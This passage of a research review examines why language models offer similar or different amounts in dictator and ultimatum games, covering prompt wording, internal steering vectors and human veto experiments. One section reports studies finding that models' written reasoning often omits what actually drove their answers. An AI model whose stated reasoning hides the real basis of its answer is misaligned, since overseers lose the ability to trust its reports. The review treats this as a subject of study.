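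DeepSeek-R1 writes out its reasoning before it answers, so its replies give some direct evidence of how it chooses offers. In one reply that Polachek and colleagues reproduce, with a stake of 20 rupees, the model identifies the situation as an ultimatum game, although the prompt never names it. It mentions studies in which people reject low offers, estimates that proposers usually offer 30 to 40 per cent, and settles on 5 rupees. In another reply, it goes back and forth between the instruction to respond as a human and the recommendation to offer the minimum, considers 1, 5, 8 and 10 rupees, and again settles on 5.

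In these replies, DeepSeek-R1 weighs the risk of rejection, even though its average gap is only 4 points. It also recognises the game without being given its name. Written reasoning is not a reliable record of what produced an answer, and two examples out of thousands could be unrepresentative. But the replies suggest that DeepSeek-R1's small gap is partly the result of a prompt that included arguments against the higher offers it was considering.

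### The effect of one more sentence

Polachek and colleagues also ran a version of the ultimatum prompt that added the sentence "Respond as if you are human." They describe it as a test of whether models respond to cues about human behaviour. But the original prompt already opens with nearly the same instruction, so the comparison tests the effect of repeating it after the recommendation to offer the minimum, just before the model answers.

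The repetition raised some models' offers by more than the veto raises people's. The researchers estimated by regression that offers rose by an average of 30 points for Kimi K1.5, 21 for Opus 4.1, 15 for GPT-4, 8 for DeepSeek-R1 and 5 for GPT-4o. Offers from GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro hardly changed. Sonnet 4.5 offered exactly 30 per cent in all 1,500 replies, down from an average of 37.

Using the estimates to work out average offers for the four lower stakes gives a different picture of the gap:

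| Proposer | Ultimatum offer, original prompt | Ultimatum offer, sentence repeated | Dictator offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K1.5 | 6% | about 36% | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 23% | about 37% | 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 20% | about 40% | 4% |

Kimi K1.5's gap goes from −31 points to about −1, and Opus 4.1's from 16 to about 36. A researcher who had only the second version would say that Kimi K1.5 offers a little over a third in both games and that Opus 4.1 is very strategic. This comparison is not matched either, because Polachek and colleagues did not add the sentence to the dictator prompt, where it might also have raised the gifts. Still, it shows that these models don't always make ultimatum offers as low as those under the original prompt.

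The increase does not show that the models can predict how people play. Most of them already offered more than the villagers did, and the extra sentence moved their offers further from the villagers'. But the villagers were unusual. An offer of 36 to 40 per cent is close to the average in ordinary ultimatum experiments, which are probably the ones that appear most in the models' training data.

Starting wealth also changed ultimatum offers, although it didn't affect what the players could win. Telling the model it already had 493 rupees lowered offers by about 15 points in GPT-4 and Kimi K1.5 and by about 9 in GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. For most other models, the drop was 4 points or less, and Gemini 1.5 Pro offered 1 point more. Andersen and colleagues found no significant effect of wealth among the villagers.

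A proposer's wealth could affect their offers in at least two ways. A rejection matters less to a richer proposer, so they may risk a lower offer. But a proposer who dislikes being ahead, and who counts their wealth as part of their lead, should offer more when they are richer. The 15-point fall in GPT-4's offers favours the first explanation, if either applies. A fall that large would also mean that mentioning wealth in only one of the two prompts could create a sizeable gap between dictator and ultimatum offers, or hide one.

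### Repeated games with 25 models

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* covers newer models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In the study, Felipe Affonso had 25 models from seven developers play 38 games, including the dictator and ultimatum games with a stake of 100 tokens. Judging by the published description, he used no system prompt and did not recommend low offers in the prompts. The temperature was 1 throughout.

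The main difference from the other studies is that the games were repeated. Most of the 38 games lasted ten rounds against the same opponent, and both players could see all earlier rounds. In a repeated ultimatum game, the responder has an extra reason to refuse a low offer, because refusing may bring a better one in the next round. Proposers therefore face a stronger threat of refusal and might offer more than they would in a single round. In the dictator game, the recipient still cannot retaliate, but the model sees its own earlier gifts and may repeat them.

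An average over ten rounds can also hide how a model plays when there is no next round. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, completely stopped cooperating in the last round of the cooperation games.

The nine frontier models, which matter most, played only one trial against each of a few scripted opponents. Sixteen models, mostly cheaper ones, played five trials against each opponent, including one another. The ten offers in a trial are not independent, because each depends on what happened earlier in that trial.

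Anthropic's six models offered between 40 and 50 per cent of the stake in the ultimatum game, and OpenAI's newest models offered less. The article compares the Anthropic range with the human average of 40 per cent. It also gives 20 to 30 per cent as the typical human gift in the dictator game, but its text and tables report no dictator offers for individual models, so the offer gap cannot be calculated from the article. Affonso's public round-by-round data include the share of the stake offered in each trial of the fairness games, so anyone could calculate the gap from them.

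Even without dictator offers, the ultimatum range is useful for judging the prompts used by Polachek and colleagues. Sonnet 4.5, one of the six Anthropic models, offered 37 per cent on average after reading their argument for a minimal offer, and at least 40 per cent in Affonso's version. Opus 4.5 is another of the six. If the identifier in Polachek and colleagues' list is right and their "Opus 4.1" was really Opus 4.5, that model offered 20 per cent in their study and at least 40 per cent in Affonso's. The recommendation may account for much of that difference, but the repeated rounds probably raised offers too, and the stakes and currency also differed.

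Anthropic's models asked for only 32 to 41 per cent in the Nash demand game, in which both players name a share at the same time and both get nothing if their demands total more than the stake. Asking for less than half leaves money unclaimed when the other player asks for half. A player might do this out of generosity or for fear of getting nothing. As with a near-equal ultimatum offer, only a game without the threat of getting nothing can distinguish the two motives.

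Cooperation in other games is a poor substitute for that missing comparison, because a model that cooperates 70 per cent of the time could give a powerless recipient half of the stake or nothing. Among models that played each other, those that cooperated more often did not demand less in bargaining. Affonso takes this as evidence that cooperativeness and hard bargaining are separate dimensions. This result resembles the finding by Harbaugh and colleagues that children's dictator gifts were almost unrelated to their ultimatum offers.

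### Plainer prompts

Dictator games without a recommendation tend to produce near-equal splits. LIRIS, a French computer science laboratory, keeps an informal online collection of game experiments with language models. In its dictator game, each model divided 100 dollars 30 times at a temperature of 0.7. GPT-4.5, Llama 3, Mistral Small and DeepSeek-R1 each kept a median of 50 dollars. Einwiller and colleagues also found mostly equal splits.

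DeepSeek-R1 gave nothing in almost all of its 1,500 dictator replies to Polachek and colleagues, but a model with the same name gave half in the other study. The most obvious difference between the two prompts is the recommendation to give the minimum. The two studies may also have run different models, because DeepSeek released smaller ones under the R1 name. If the recommendation caused the difference in giving, DeepSeek-R1's positive gap of 4 points describes its response to the prompt with the recommendation and not how it usually divides money.

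LIRIS also has its models play the ultimatum proposer with 100 dollars, and treats the offer as reflecting a model's intrinsic social preferences. But a model that offers half could also be trying to avoid rejection.

Test sets published in June 2026, such as *BehaviorBench*, also include both games, and their prompts leave out the argument for a minimal offer. *BehaviorBench* (2026) tests models on tasks from behavioural science and has the model divide 100 dollars. Its dictator prompt adds that the other player "simply receives your choice", while its ultimatum prompt explains the rejection rule. Only the ultimatum prompt names the players Proposer and Responder, a mismatch similar to the one in Zhang and colleagues' prompts. The system prompt also describes the model as a player in an economics game, which could lead it to answer as it thinks participants in such games do.

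*Measuring Behavior Portability in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the model an "endowment" of dollars in the dictator game and asks how many it chooses "to give away" to an anonymous participant. The money therefore belongs to the model before the game begins, whereas the *BehaviorBench* prompt presents a sum for the model to divide. In people, who holds the money at the start can change dictator gifts considerably, so dictator offers from the two test sets should not be compared directly.

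The same study uses two prompt endings. One asks for only a number or letter, and the other asks the model to think through the problem step by step before answering. Running both games with both endings would show whether a gap near zero appears only when a model has no chance to consider what the responder might do. Polachek and colleagues' prompts do not allow this comparison because they all ask for a bare number, and only DeepSeek-R1 wrote out its reasoning first.

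## Why a model might offer the same in both games

When Polachek and colleagues tested GPT-5.1, it offered 48 per cent of 200,000 rupees in the ultimatum game and 47 per cent in the dictator game. Several causes could produce such a small gap. The model's answers may consistently favour equal outcomes, or it may offer half of any sum by default. It may fail to account for the responder's power to refuse, or it may account for it but predict that people will accept low offers. It may also repeat descriptions of earlier experiments from its training data.

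The causes would produce different results in tests beyond the two standard games. The table lists the results expected from each cause in those games, in a dictator game where the recipient gets four units for every unit given, and on a direct question about how likely a responder is to accept 10 out of 100.

| Cause | Offers in the two games | Gift when each unit becomes 4 | Stated chance that 10 is accepted |
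|---|---|---|---|
| Strong preference for equal outcomes | Half in both | 20 | Any |
| Equal-split default | Half in both | 50 | Any |
| Overlooking the veto | The same in both, at any level | Any | Any |
| Expecting people to accept low offers | Nearly the same in both, at any level | Any | High |
| Repeating known experiments | About 40 in the ultimatum game, 25 to 30 in the dictator game | Any | Low |

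A model that repeats the results of human experiments should show a clear gap between the two offers. Its gap would be near zero only if it recalled the same fact for both games, for example that many people split equally. A gap near zero can also have several causes at once.

### Equal outcomes or half of the sum

A model might offer the same amount in both games because it prefers equal outcomes and so bases its offer on what each player ends up with, or because it halves the number in the prompt by default.

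Changing the value of a gift distinguishes a model that aims for equal payoffs from one that always gives half. Zhang and colleagues ran versions of the dictator game in which the recipient got $0.25 or $4 for each dollar the model gave up. With $100 to divide, the first model would give $80 when gifts shrink to a quarter, leaving each player with $20, and $20 when gifts quadruple, leaving each with $80. The second would keep $50 both times, while the recipient would get $12.50 or $200.

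Many people who dislike being ahead would still not give up $80 so that someone else gets $20. Under the Fehr-Schmidt utility, each dollar given shrinks the proposer's lead by one dollar plus the multiplier, which is the number of dollars the recipient gets for it. Giving raises the proposer's utility only if β, the dislike of being ahead, is above 1 ÷ (1 + multiplier). That threshold is 0.8 when gifts shrink to a quarter, 0.5 in the ordinary game and 0.2 when gifts quadruple.

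| Proposer | Each dollar becomes $0.25 | Ordinary game | Each dollar becomes $4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| β = 0.9 | 80 | 50 | 20 |
| β = 0.6 | 0 | 50 | 20 |
| β = 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Equal-split default | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Cares only about the players' total | 0 | Any amount | 100 |

Only the default gives 50 at every multiplier. Zhang and colleagues studied Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and plot its gifts in these two versions as curves, without printing averages, so their text does not show whether the model moved towards 80 and 20 or stayed near 50.

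Their trust game gives some indirect evidence. In that game the model has $100 and decides how much to send to another player, who receives triple that amount and may return some of it. The model sent 16.4 per cent on average, although it gave 46.4 per cent in the ordinary dictator game. A model that halved any sum of $100 would have sent $50. If this model has an equal-split default, it must depend on the wording, perhaps on the instruction to "divide" the money. The result doesn't fit a preference for equal outcomes well either. A player who wanted equal amounts and expected nothing back would send $25, leaving each player with $75.

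Preferences are also hard to tell apart from rules in people. Niszczota and Antoniou explain human dictator giving with a theory by Kimbrough and Vostroknutov, in which people feel psychological discomfort when they depart from the norm of an equal split. The discomfort is greater for larger departures and for people who tend more strongly to follow rules. On this account, a person who gives half is also following a rule, and their offers in the multiplier games show which one. Someone whose rule is equal final amounts gives 80 in one game and 20 in the other, while someone whose rule is to hand over half gives 50 in both.

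### Where an equal-split default might come from

A default could come from the text a model learned from. Polachek and colleagues suggest that models trained on internet text, which often emphasises fairness, may fall back on socially desirable answers without evaluating the payoffs. It could also come from later training, when developers usually reward replies that people rate highly, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Araujo and Uhlig (2026), in *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, suspect that this training makes some models too polite to bargain well.

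Neither study tests its suggestion. Comparing a model before and after the adjustment would help test both, because a default learned from text should already be present before the adjustment. The comparison is difficult because an unadjusted model continues text and may not treat the prompt as a question to answer.

Araujo and Uhlig report a result that fits training to be agreeable better than it fits a fixed default. They had models propose in the ultimatum game either for themselves or as advisers to a user. With $10 to divide and another AI as responder, they estimate by regression that Llama 3.3 70B offered an average of about 92 per cent when it played for itself and about 20 per cent when it advised a user. A model trained to be helpful might give away its own money while protecting the user's. A rule of halving every sum, or a settled preference for equal outcomes, would produce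 offers of 50 per cent in both roles.

### Changing offers from inside the model

Prompts show only a model's answers. Zhang and colleagues also looked for the internal activity that affects those answers. *Steering Prosocial AI Agents* (Ma, 2025) had already proposed methods for probing and modifying a model's internal representations in the dictator game. Zhang and colleagues also tested whether changes found in that game carry over to other games.

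At each of its 32 layers, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct represents a prompt as a long list of numbers in which many signals overlap. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites this list as a combination of a few "features" from a very large dictionary. These features often correspond to something recognisable, such as a topic or a word.

The researchers gave the model two dictator prompts that differed in one word, "generous" or "selfish", and compared its internal activity at the end of each prompt. They measured how much of the difference lay along each feature. They repeated this with eight variations, which changed the stake to $20, $70 or $128, replaced the adjectives with words such as "prosocial" and "egoistic", or reworded the task. They kept only features that ranked highly in every pair and always pointed the same way, then chose the 2,048 strongest, or 0.024 per cent of all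 features.

To sort the features, they checked which ones were active on six standard sets of test questions. Three sets require quick judgements, such as whether a film review is positive, and three require several steps of reasoning, such as school arithmetic. This gave 327 features associated with quick judgements and 328 with reasoning. The researchers call these groups System 1 and System 2, but note that the labels do not mean the model thinks in two human-like ways.

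They then ran the generous prompt again and overwrote one group of features with the values recorded under the selfish prompt (activation patching). Without patching, the model gave an average of 49.1 per cent under the generous prompt and 22.1 per cent under the selfish one. Patching the reasoning group lowered the average gift under the generous prompt by 10.3 percentage points, to about 39 per cent, so this group accounts for a little over a third of the 27-point difference between the two prompts. Patching the quick-judgement group lowered the gift by 1.0 point, and patching a random set of the same size from the unsorted features lowered it by 0.6.

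These features distinguish a model told to be generous from one told to be selfish, but they may not be why the model gives 46.4 per cent when the prompt contains neither word. A habit of splitting evenly could produce that gift while these features were mostly inactive. Removing them under the neutral prompt, without adding any selfish activity, would test this more directly.

### One internal cause for both offers

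Zhang and colleagues combined the differences in both sorted groups into a steering vector, a set of numbers they could add to the model's internal activity under a neutral prompt. Adding it moved dictator gifts towards an equal split, and subtracting it moved them towards zero. The vector came only from the dictator game, but it also moved the model's ultimatum offers up and down. The researchers consider this consistent with the model using some of the same internal representations in both games.

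If the model cared about the other player, we would expect its two offers to have a common cause. They would also have one if the model followed a halving rule or tended to choose larger or smaller amounts. The steering vector therefore shows that the two offers share a control, but not what that control represents.

Adding the vector also raised the smallest offer the model would accept as responder. A purely generous responder would accept lower offers, since a rejection hurts the proposer. The result fits a belief in equal splits, which would lead the model to give more as proposer and demand more as responder. But it also fits a tendency to write numbers nearer the middle of the range, because the model raised its number both when the money went to the other player and when it went to itself.

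The researchers' labels for the features do not settle this either. They counted a feature as being about fairness if it made the model more likely to write words such as "equal", "fair", "half", "middle" or "50". One of these features promotes variants of "intermediate" and "middle", so it might represent fairness or only the middle of a range. A feature tied only to the number 50 probably would not have been selected, though, because half of $20, $70 or $128 is not 50.

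Steering barely changed the model's answers to three arithmetic puzzles, which suggests that it does not simply shift every number. But the puzzles have fixed correct answers (1, 5 and 7), and none offers a range to choose from. Asking the model to pick any number from 0 to 100 would be a harder test, because it would reveal a vector that pushed answers towards the middle.

The trust game results make it less likely that the vector represents a preference for equal outcomes. Adding the vector raised the average amount sent from 16.4 to 43.2 per cent, well above the 25 per cent that would leave both players with equal amounts before any money is returned. A sender who prefers equal outcomes might still send that much if they expected a good return, so the result is only suggestive.

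Zhang and colleagues plot the ultimatum offers without steering but do not report their average, so their published results do not give the model's offer gap. Even the exact gap would reveal little about how the model responds to the veto, because its dictator gift is already so close to half.

Subtracting the vector could reveal more than the unsteered gap does. A proposer with a β of 0.6 who thinks 40 is a safe offer gives 50 in both games. If the dislike of being ahead disappears, the dictator gift falls to 0 but the ultimatum offer falls only to 40, because the fear of rejection remains. A proposer who overlooks the veto would drop to 0 in both games. The 40-point gap would therefore show a response to the veto that fair-mindedness had hidden.

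The researchers have already subtracted the vector in both games and report that offers fell in each. The averages would show whether the dictator gift fell further. Even if both offers fell to nearly zero, the model might know the rule and expect selfish responders, so the test would need a question about acceptance.

### Overlooking the veto and expecting acceptance

A proposer that overlooks the responder's veto and one that expects the responder to accept any offer make the same choices, but they would answer questions about the rules and the responder differently.

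Comprehension questions can detect a model that has misunderstood the veto, like the GPT-3.5 model that answered that a proposer keeps the whole €10 after a rejection. A correct answer shows that the model can work out the rule when a question draws attention to it, but the model might still write its offer without using the rule, especially when the prompt asks for only a number.

Araujo and Uhlig provide evidence on beliefs because they had six models play both proposer and responder in ultimatum games, with stakes from $10 to $10,000. Their prompts did not name the game. They asked how much to propose "and why", and required the model to give its reason before the amount. The study had no dictator game, so it does not measure the gap between dictator and ultimatum offers.

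The table shows each model's average offer as proposer and the smallest share it said a responder should accept.

| Model | Average offer | Smallest acceptable share |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 7.5% | 0.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23.2% | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill 32B | 33.1% | 16.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44.1% | 10.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 62.3% | 46.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 67.9% | 36.3% |

GPT-5 mini is the clearest case of a model that predicts people will accept low offers. In one reply, it reasoned that a rational responder accepts anything above zero, so offering 1 per cent would earn the most. If it gave nothing as a dictator, the gap between its two offers would be small even though it had accounted for the responder's veto.

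Every model offered more on average than it would require as a responder. A selfish proposer who expected others to respond as it does would offer just enough to meet its own threshold. Either the models expect responders to be more demanding than they are, or they offer extra for some other reason. Mistral and the small Llama model offered the most and required the most. They may assume that responders require as much as they do, or a tendency to favour large shares may affect both their offers and their thresholds, as in the steering experiment.

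Four of the six models also offered more to a human responder than to an AI when the other conditions were held constant. The distilled DeepSeek model offered about 27 points more, the small Llama about 13, and GPT-5 mini and Mistral about 7 each. Gemma offered a human about 24 points less than an AI. The four may expect people to refuse low offers more often than machines do, or they may simply favour people, which would also raise their gifts in the dictator game. If the extra amount disappeared when the human could not refuse, fear of rejection would explain it.

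Araujo and Uhlig conclude that the models do not try to maximise their expected payoff. They assume that a human responder accepts any offer of at least 25 per cent, and calculate how much of the best possible payoff each proposal gives up. By this measure, even a proposer who offers 40 to 45 per cent, the most profitable range against real responders according to Cooper and Kagel, would give up 20 to 27 per cent. Small losses are therefore compatible with sensible bargaining, but the 96 per cent that the larger Llama gave up when it played for itself against another AI is too large to explain this way.

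### Offers above half

Average offers of 62 and 68 per cent are hard to explain as ordinary fairness, because they leave the proposer with less than the responder. Araujo and Uhlig call this behaviour the "Altruistic Mode". But the models' written reasons are mostly about avoiding rejection. Many replies describe rejection as the main danger and recommend offering more to reduce the risk, and they usually present fairness as a way to get the offer accepted. In one reply, Mistral advised a user to keep $1 of $10 and offer $9 to an AI responder to make acceptance likely.

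Such a model may be generous, or it may greatly overestimate the risk of rejection. If the responder is certain to accept $9, offering that much leaves the proposer $1, while an accepted equal split leaves $5. The $9 offer therefore earns the proposer more on average only if the chance that the responder accepts an equal split is below 20 per cent. For the small Llama's average offer of 67.9 per cent, the same calculation gives a limit of 64 per cent. In the Dutch experiment by Bellemare and colleagues, more than 90 per cent of responders accepted offers close to half.

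A dictator game would help distinguish the two explanations. A proposer who offers 68 per cent only out of fear of rejection should give much less when nobody can refuse. If its dictator gift were 20 per cent, the gap would be 48 points, twice that of the paid players in 1994. A proposer who offers 68 per cent out of generosity should give about the same in both games, so its gap would be near zero even though it split the money equally in neither. Einwiller and colleagues found that some models, including Llama 3 70B, sometimes gave away more than half as dictators, so fear is unlikely to explain every offer above half.

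Instructions may also make the gap harder to interpret. A model told to help a user might interpret the task as getting a deal accepted, whatever the user earns from it. It would then raise its offer because of the veto, without weighing the user's money against the risk of rejection. The gap would correctly reflect the model's response to the veto, but calling that response strategic would imply a calculation the model may not have made.

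### Repeating known experiments

Both games are among the most studied in economics, and models' training data probably includes many descriptions of the results. Araujo and Uhlig considered whether the models were copying published responses, which they call "Parrot Mode", and concluded from the models' written reasons that copying plays little or no role.

The models' offers are better evidence than their reasons that they were not simply repeating published findings. Published ultimatum offers average around 40 per cent, while GPT-5 mini offered 7.5 per cent and the small Llama 67.9 per cent. Human offers also barely fell when experimenters in Slovakia raised the stake, but the small Llama's offers fell by about 13 percentage points for every tenfold increase, and the larger Llama's by about 9. A model that repeated the usual findings should have changed its offers much less.

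Recalling earlier studies can still influence a model that does not copy an average. DeepSeek-R1 cited such studies in its reasoning but offered less than the usual amount it remembered. Tak and colleagues raise a similar possibility for responders. They prompted models into different emotional states and had them accept or reject unfair splits. The results were consistent, which they suggest may reflect how well the training data cover emotion in the ultimatum game.

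A model that relies on recall may respond to the veto in the standard game but not when the same rule appears in an unfamiliar setting. Its gap in the standard game would then overstate its ability to anticipate a refusal in a real negotiation. Conversely, a model might remember that "people split equally" and offer half in a textbook game, although it would respond to the threat of refusal in a setting it did not recognise.

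### Written reasons as evidence of motive

The reasoning a model writes before it answers is unreliable evidence for deciding between these causes. Researchers have found that such reasoning is often not faithful, meaning that it doesn't reflect what actually led to the answer. In a common test, they put a hint in the prompt and check whether a model that follows the hint mentions it. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a finding that reasoning models disclosed their reliance on hints less than 20 per cent of the time.

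DeepSeek-R1 may do somewhat better than ordinary models. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes an earlier comparison in which it and two other reasoning models were much more faithful than their non-reasoning counterparts. But that comparison used multiple-choice questions, not tasks about dividing money, and tested only one kind of hint, which appealed to the model's tendency to agree with the user.

*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews evidence that a model's reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to do the task well, but that models also often keep writing long after they have settled on an answer. Offering half of 100 dollars requires no reasoning, so a model's explanation of that offer is weak evidence of what caused it. The reasoning would be more informative in a game where the best offer takes several steps to calculate.

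The research on hints suggests treating what a model mentions differently from what it leaves out. If a model correctly describes what happens after a rejection, ignorance of the veto is unlikely to explain its offer, though the description doesn't show that the rule affected the amount. If a model never mentions published experiments, they may still have influenced its offer. This weakens Araujo and Uhlig's case against copying, which relies on the absence of such references. They themselves warn that the reasons models give do not reliably show that coherent optimisation produced an offer.

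The two DeepSeek-R1 replies that Polachek and colleagues print are also unrepresentative. Both end with an offer of 5 out of 20 rupees, or 25 per cent, and one includes the concern that an offer of 1 or 2 rupees would insult the responder and cost the model the 19 rupees it could have kept. But the model's average ultimatum offer at that stake was only about 6 per cent, so at most about a quarter of its offers could have been 5 rupees, even if all the others were zero. The replies are therefore weak evidence of why the model usually offers almost nothing.

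A model's statement that it values fairness can't replace a dictator game. *Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?* (2025) compared the altruism that 24 models reported with their choices between helping themselves and helping others, and found a mismatch between the two.

Experimenters can test whether a model's written reasoning affects its offer by altering or removing the reasoning. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) lists several methods that researchers have used on other tasks. They ask for the answer without any reasoning, insert mistakes into the reasoning, paraphrase it, or replace it with meaningless filler. If the answer stays the same without the reasoning, the model probably did not need the reasoning to reach it.

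An experimenter could test whether a model's written reasoning affects its ultimatum offer by editing that reasoning. In a DeepSeek-R1 reply, for example, the experimenter could replace the passage about people rejecting low offers with one about people accepting almost anything, then let the model continue from there. If the offer fell from 5 rupees to 1, the passage about rejection would have affected the choice. If it stayed at 5, the offer would have had some other cause. The experimenter would have to repeat the edit many times because the model's offers vary between replies.

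## Tests that change the strength of the rejection threat

The responder has a full veto in the ultimatum game and none in the dictator game. An agent that offers half in both games could have several reasons. Experimenters can help distinguish them by weakening the veto in steps, or by having the responder demand more than half, because they predict different offers under those rules.

### Refusals that destroy part of the money

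Suleiman's *Expectations and Fairness in a Modified Ultimatum Game* (1996) weakened the threat by multiplying both players' proposed payoffs by a fixed factor, λ, when the responder refused. If the proposer offers 30 out of 100 and λ is 0.5, a refusal leaves the responder with 15 and the proposer with 35. A λ of 0 gives the ultimatum game, and a λ of 1 gives the dictator game, because a refusal then changes nothing.

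Standard game theory predicts the same tiny offer whatever the value of λ below 1, since a selfish responder never gains by refusing. A proposer who expects some refusals should respond to λ, however. Under the Fehr-Schmidt utility, shrinking both payoffs shrinks the value of the outcome by the same factor, so an offer of x is worth

U(x) × [λ + (1 − λ) × p(x)]

where p(x) is again the proposer's estimate of the chance of acceptance. With the earlier belief that the chance rises steadily to certainty at an offer of 40, the best offers are:

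| Proposer | λ = 0 (ultimatum) | λ = 1/3 | λ = 1/2 | λ = 2/3 | λ = 1 (dictator) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish (β = 0) | 40 | 40 | 30 | 10 | 0 |
| Dislikes being ahead a little (β = 0.4) | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| Dislikes being ahead a lot (β = 0.6) | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Offers half by habit | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Repeats average human results | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 28 |

The selfish proposer and the one with a β of 0.4 have the same offer gap of 40 points, but at a λ of 2/3 the selfish proposer offers 10 and the other offers 40. Giving up a unit lowers the selfish proposer's utility by 1 but the other's by only 0.2, because it also shrinks a lead they dislike, so a weaker threat is enough to make them give. At a λ of 0.9, both proposers would offer zero because they would lose almost nothing from a refusal, but a model that repeats published averages whenever it recognises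 an ultimatum game would still offer 40.

The proposer with a β of 0.6 and the one who splits equally by habit both offer 50 however weak the rejection threat is. Only a test with a responder who refuses an equal split can distinguish them.

Güth and Kovács (2000), in *Why Do People Veto?*, report that Suleiman's dictators gave 28 per cent on average. Offers were about 50 per cent higher when a refusal destroyed at least 80 per cent of the money than when it destroyed 20 per cent or less. In their own experiment, 40 proposers at the University of Debrecen in Hungary each made an offer from a stake of 3,000 forints (about $12) for each of four values of λ. First-round offers averaged 36 per cent at a λ of 0, 28 per cent at 1/3, 25 per cent at 2/3 and 12 per cent at 1. A second round with new partners gave almost the same results.

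The averages fall steadily, but only 17 of the 40 proposers followed that pattern in both rounds, never offering less to a responder with more power and offering more under a full veto than under none. Only one proposer offered about half at all four levels in both rounds. Constant equal splitting therefore seems rare in people when they have to consider several levels of threat together, which would make it more notable in a model.

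Responders barely reacted to λ. The smallest offers they would accept averaged about 42 per cent of the stake under a full veto and 44 per cent at each of the two weaker levels. Fehr-Schmidt utility predicts this, because a responder refuses an offer that feels worse than nothing, and shrinking such an outcome by any amount improves it. The proposers' lower offers at the weaker levels are therefore better explained by how much they would lose from a refusal than by a belief that responders would accept less.

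### Refusals that cost one player more than the other

Suleiman's rule shrinks both payoffs equally. Güth and Kocher describe a wider family of games in which the proposer and the responder can keep different fractions after a refusal:

| Game | Fraction the proposer keeps | Fraction the responder keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Ultimatum game | 0 | 0 |
| Suleiman's game | λ | λ |
| Fellner and Güth's game | λ | 1 − λ |
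| Impunity game | 1 | 0 |
| Dictator game, with a refusal that changes nothing | 1 | 1 |

In *What limits escalation?*, Fellner and Güth (2003) used the rule in the third line to vary what they call threat power, the ability to impose a large loss on someone at a small cost to oneself. If the proposer offers 30 out of 100 and λ is 0.25, a refusal costs the proposer 52.5 and the responder 7.5. At a λ of 0.75, it costs the proposer 17.5 and the responder 22.5. Proposers were greedier when λ was high. Responders also adjusted to their threat power, but they punished greed to a large extent, whatever it cost them.

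Proposers also influence how much it costs responders to punish them. In the ordinary ultimatum game, refusing an offer of 20 out of 100 costs the proposer four times as much as the responder, while refusing an equal split costs them the same. Güth and Kocher conclude from these experiments that the ratio of the two losses can be crucial, although responders can expect some generosity even when they cannot punish.

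The impunity game tests whether responders get better offers merely because they can object. A responder who refuses an offer gets nothing, but the proposer still keeps their own share. According to Bolton and colleagues, Bolton and Zwick compared it in 1995 with an ultimatum game in which the proposer could divide $4 only equally or unevenly. The uneven split gave the responder between $0.20 and $1.80, depending on the trial. Ten proposers and ten responders played ten games in each condition and never met the same partner twice.

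In the last five games of the ultimatum condition, 30 per cent of pairs ended with the uneven split offered and accepted. Hiding the players' choices from the experimenter raised this to 46 per cent. Making refusals harmless to the proposer raised it to 100 per cent, even though responders could still turn the split down and the experimenter could see which proposers chose it. The two-option design probably exaggerates the effect, because a proposer who wanted to give 30 per cent of the money could not do so. The players also earned money over ten games, and Bolton and colleagues attribute the difference from ordinary dictator giving to dictators' tendency to think about the money from the whole session.

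Güth and Huck ran four games in 1997 that differ in the responder's veto power. Güth and Kocher place these games, like Bolton and Zwick's, at the corners of the family, where each player keeps all or none of their proposed share after a rejection. These games can show whether a model responds to the word "reject" or to its consequences. In the impunity game, the responder can reject the offer, but the proposer loses nothing. A model that offers 40 in the ultimatum game, 40 in the impunity game and 10 in a dictator game that does not mention rejection is responding to the word. If it offers 10 in the impunity game as well, it is responding to the risk of losing its own share.

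Varying only the fractions also solves much of the problem of matching prompts. Güth and Kocher recommend using the same instructions for every game and changing only the numbers, which limits the hints that wording can give about how to play. In a dictator prompt, the rule would then be that after a rejection each player keeps 100 per cent of the proposed amount. That rule may look odd, but the rest of the wording stays the same as in the ultimatum game.

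### When the responder has no power at all

In the tests so far, offers fell as the responder lost power. *Less power or powerless?* (2008) reports an exception in a modified ultimatum game. People lowered their offers as the balance of power shifted in their favour, but raised them again when the recipient was completely powerless. The study's explanation is that people then stop treating the situation as bargaining and start to feel responsible for the other person. A statistical analysis supported this feeling of responsibility as the link between powerlessness and higher offers.

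Recipients did not anticipate the generosity. They preferred more power to less and expected to earn more with it, especially when the alternative was none. A recipient choosing between a very weak veto and no veto would therefore tend to choose the weak veto, and might get a lower offer as a result.

A rise in offers when the veto is removed entirely would undermine the usual reading of the offer gap, which takes the dictator gift as the amount a proposer would give in the ultimatum game without fear of rejection. Suppose a group offers 45 under a full veto, 35 when a refusal destroys half the money, 20 when it destroys a tenth, and 30 when the recipient cannot refuse. The usual subtraction gives a gap of 15 points, so a third of the ultimatum offer counts as strategic. Compared with the offer under the weakest threat, the full veto adds 25 points, more than half of the ultimatum offer.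 Ten points of the dictator gift appear only when the recipient cannot refuse, so they can't be part of what the proposer gives when bargaining.

If offers rise as the rejection threat weakens, fairness and fear of rejection together cannot explain the pattern, just as they cannot explain a negative offer gap. The rise means that the proposer's concern for the other player depends on how much power that player has.

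Other evidence for the rise is mixed. Suleiman's proposers also gave more to recipients without any veto than to those whose refusal destroyed 20 per cent of the money. Güth and Kovács suggest that a veto may make proposers less generous because they stop feeling responsible for a recipient who is no longer helpless. *Developing a sentence level fairness metric using word embeddings* cites a study by van Dijk and Vermunt in which people felt more strongly that they ought to share fairly in the dictator game than in the ultimatum game.

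Güth and Kovács found no rise in their own experiment, where the offer fell from 25 to 12 per cent at the last step. But their weakest veto still destroyed a third of the money, so they would have missed a dip at lower levels. Their responders also started with 1,500 forints, which they could bid for veto power. Those without a veto had usually kept that money, and had perhaps chosen not to bid enough. Güth and Kovács raise the possibility that proposers feel little responsibility for someone who already has half as much as the stake, or who seems to have chosen a weak position.

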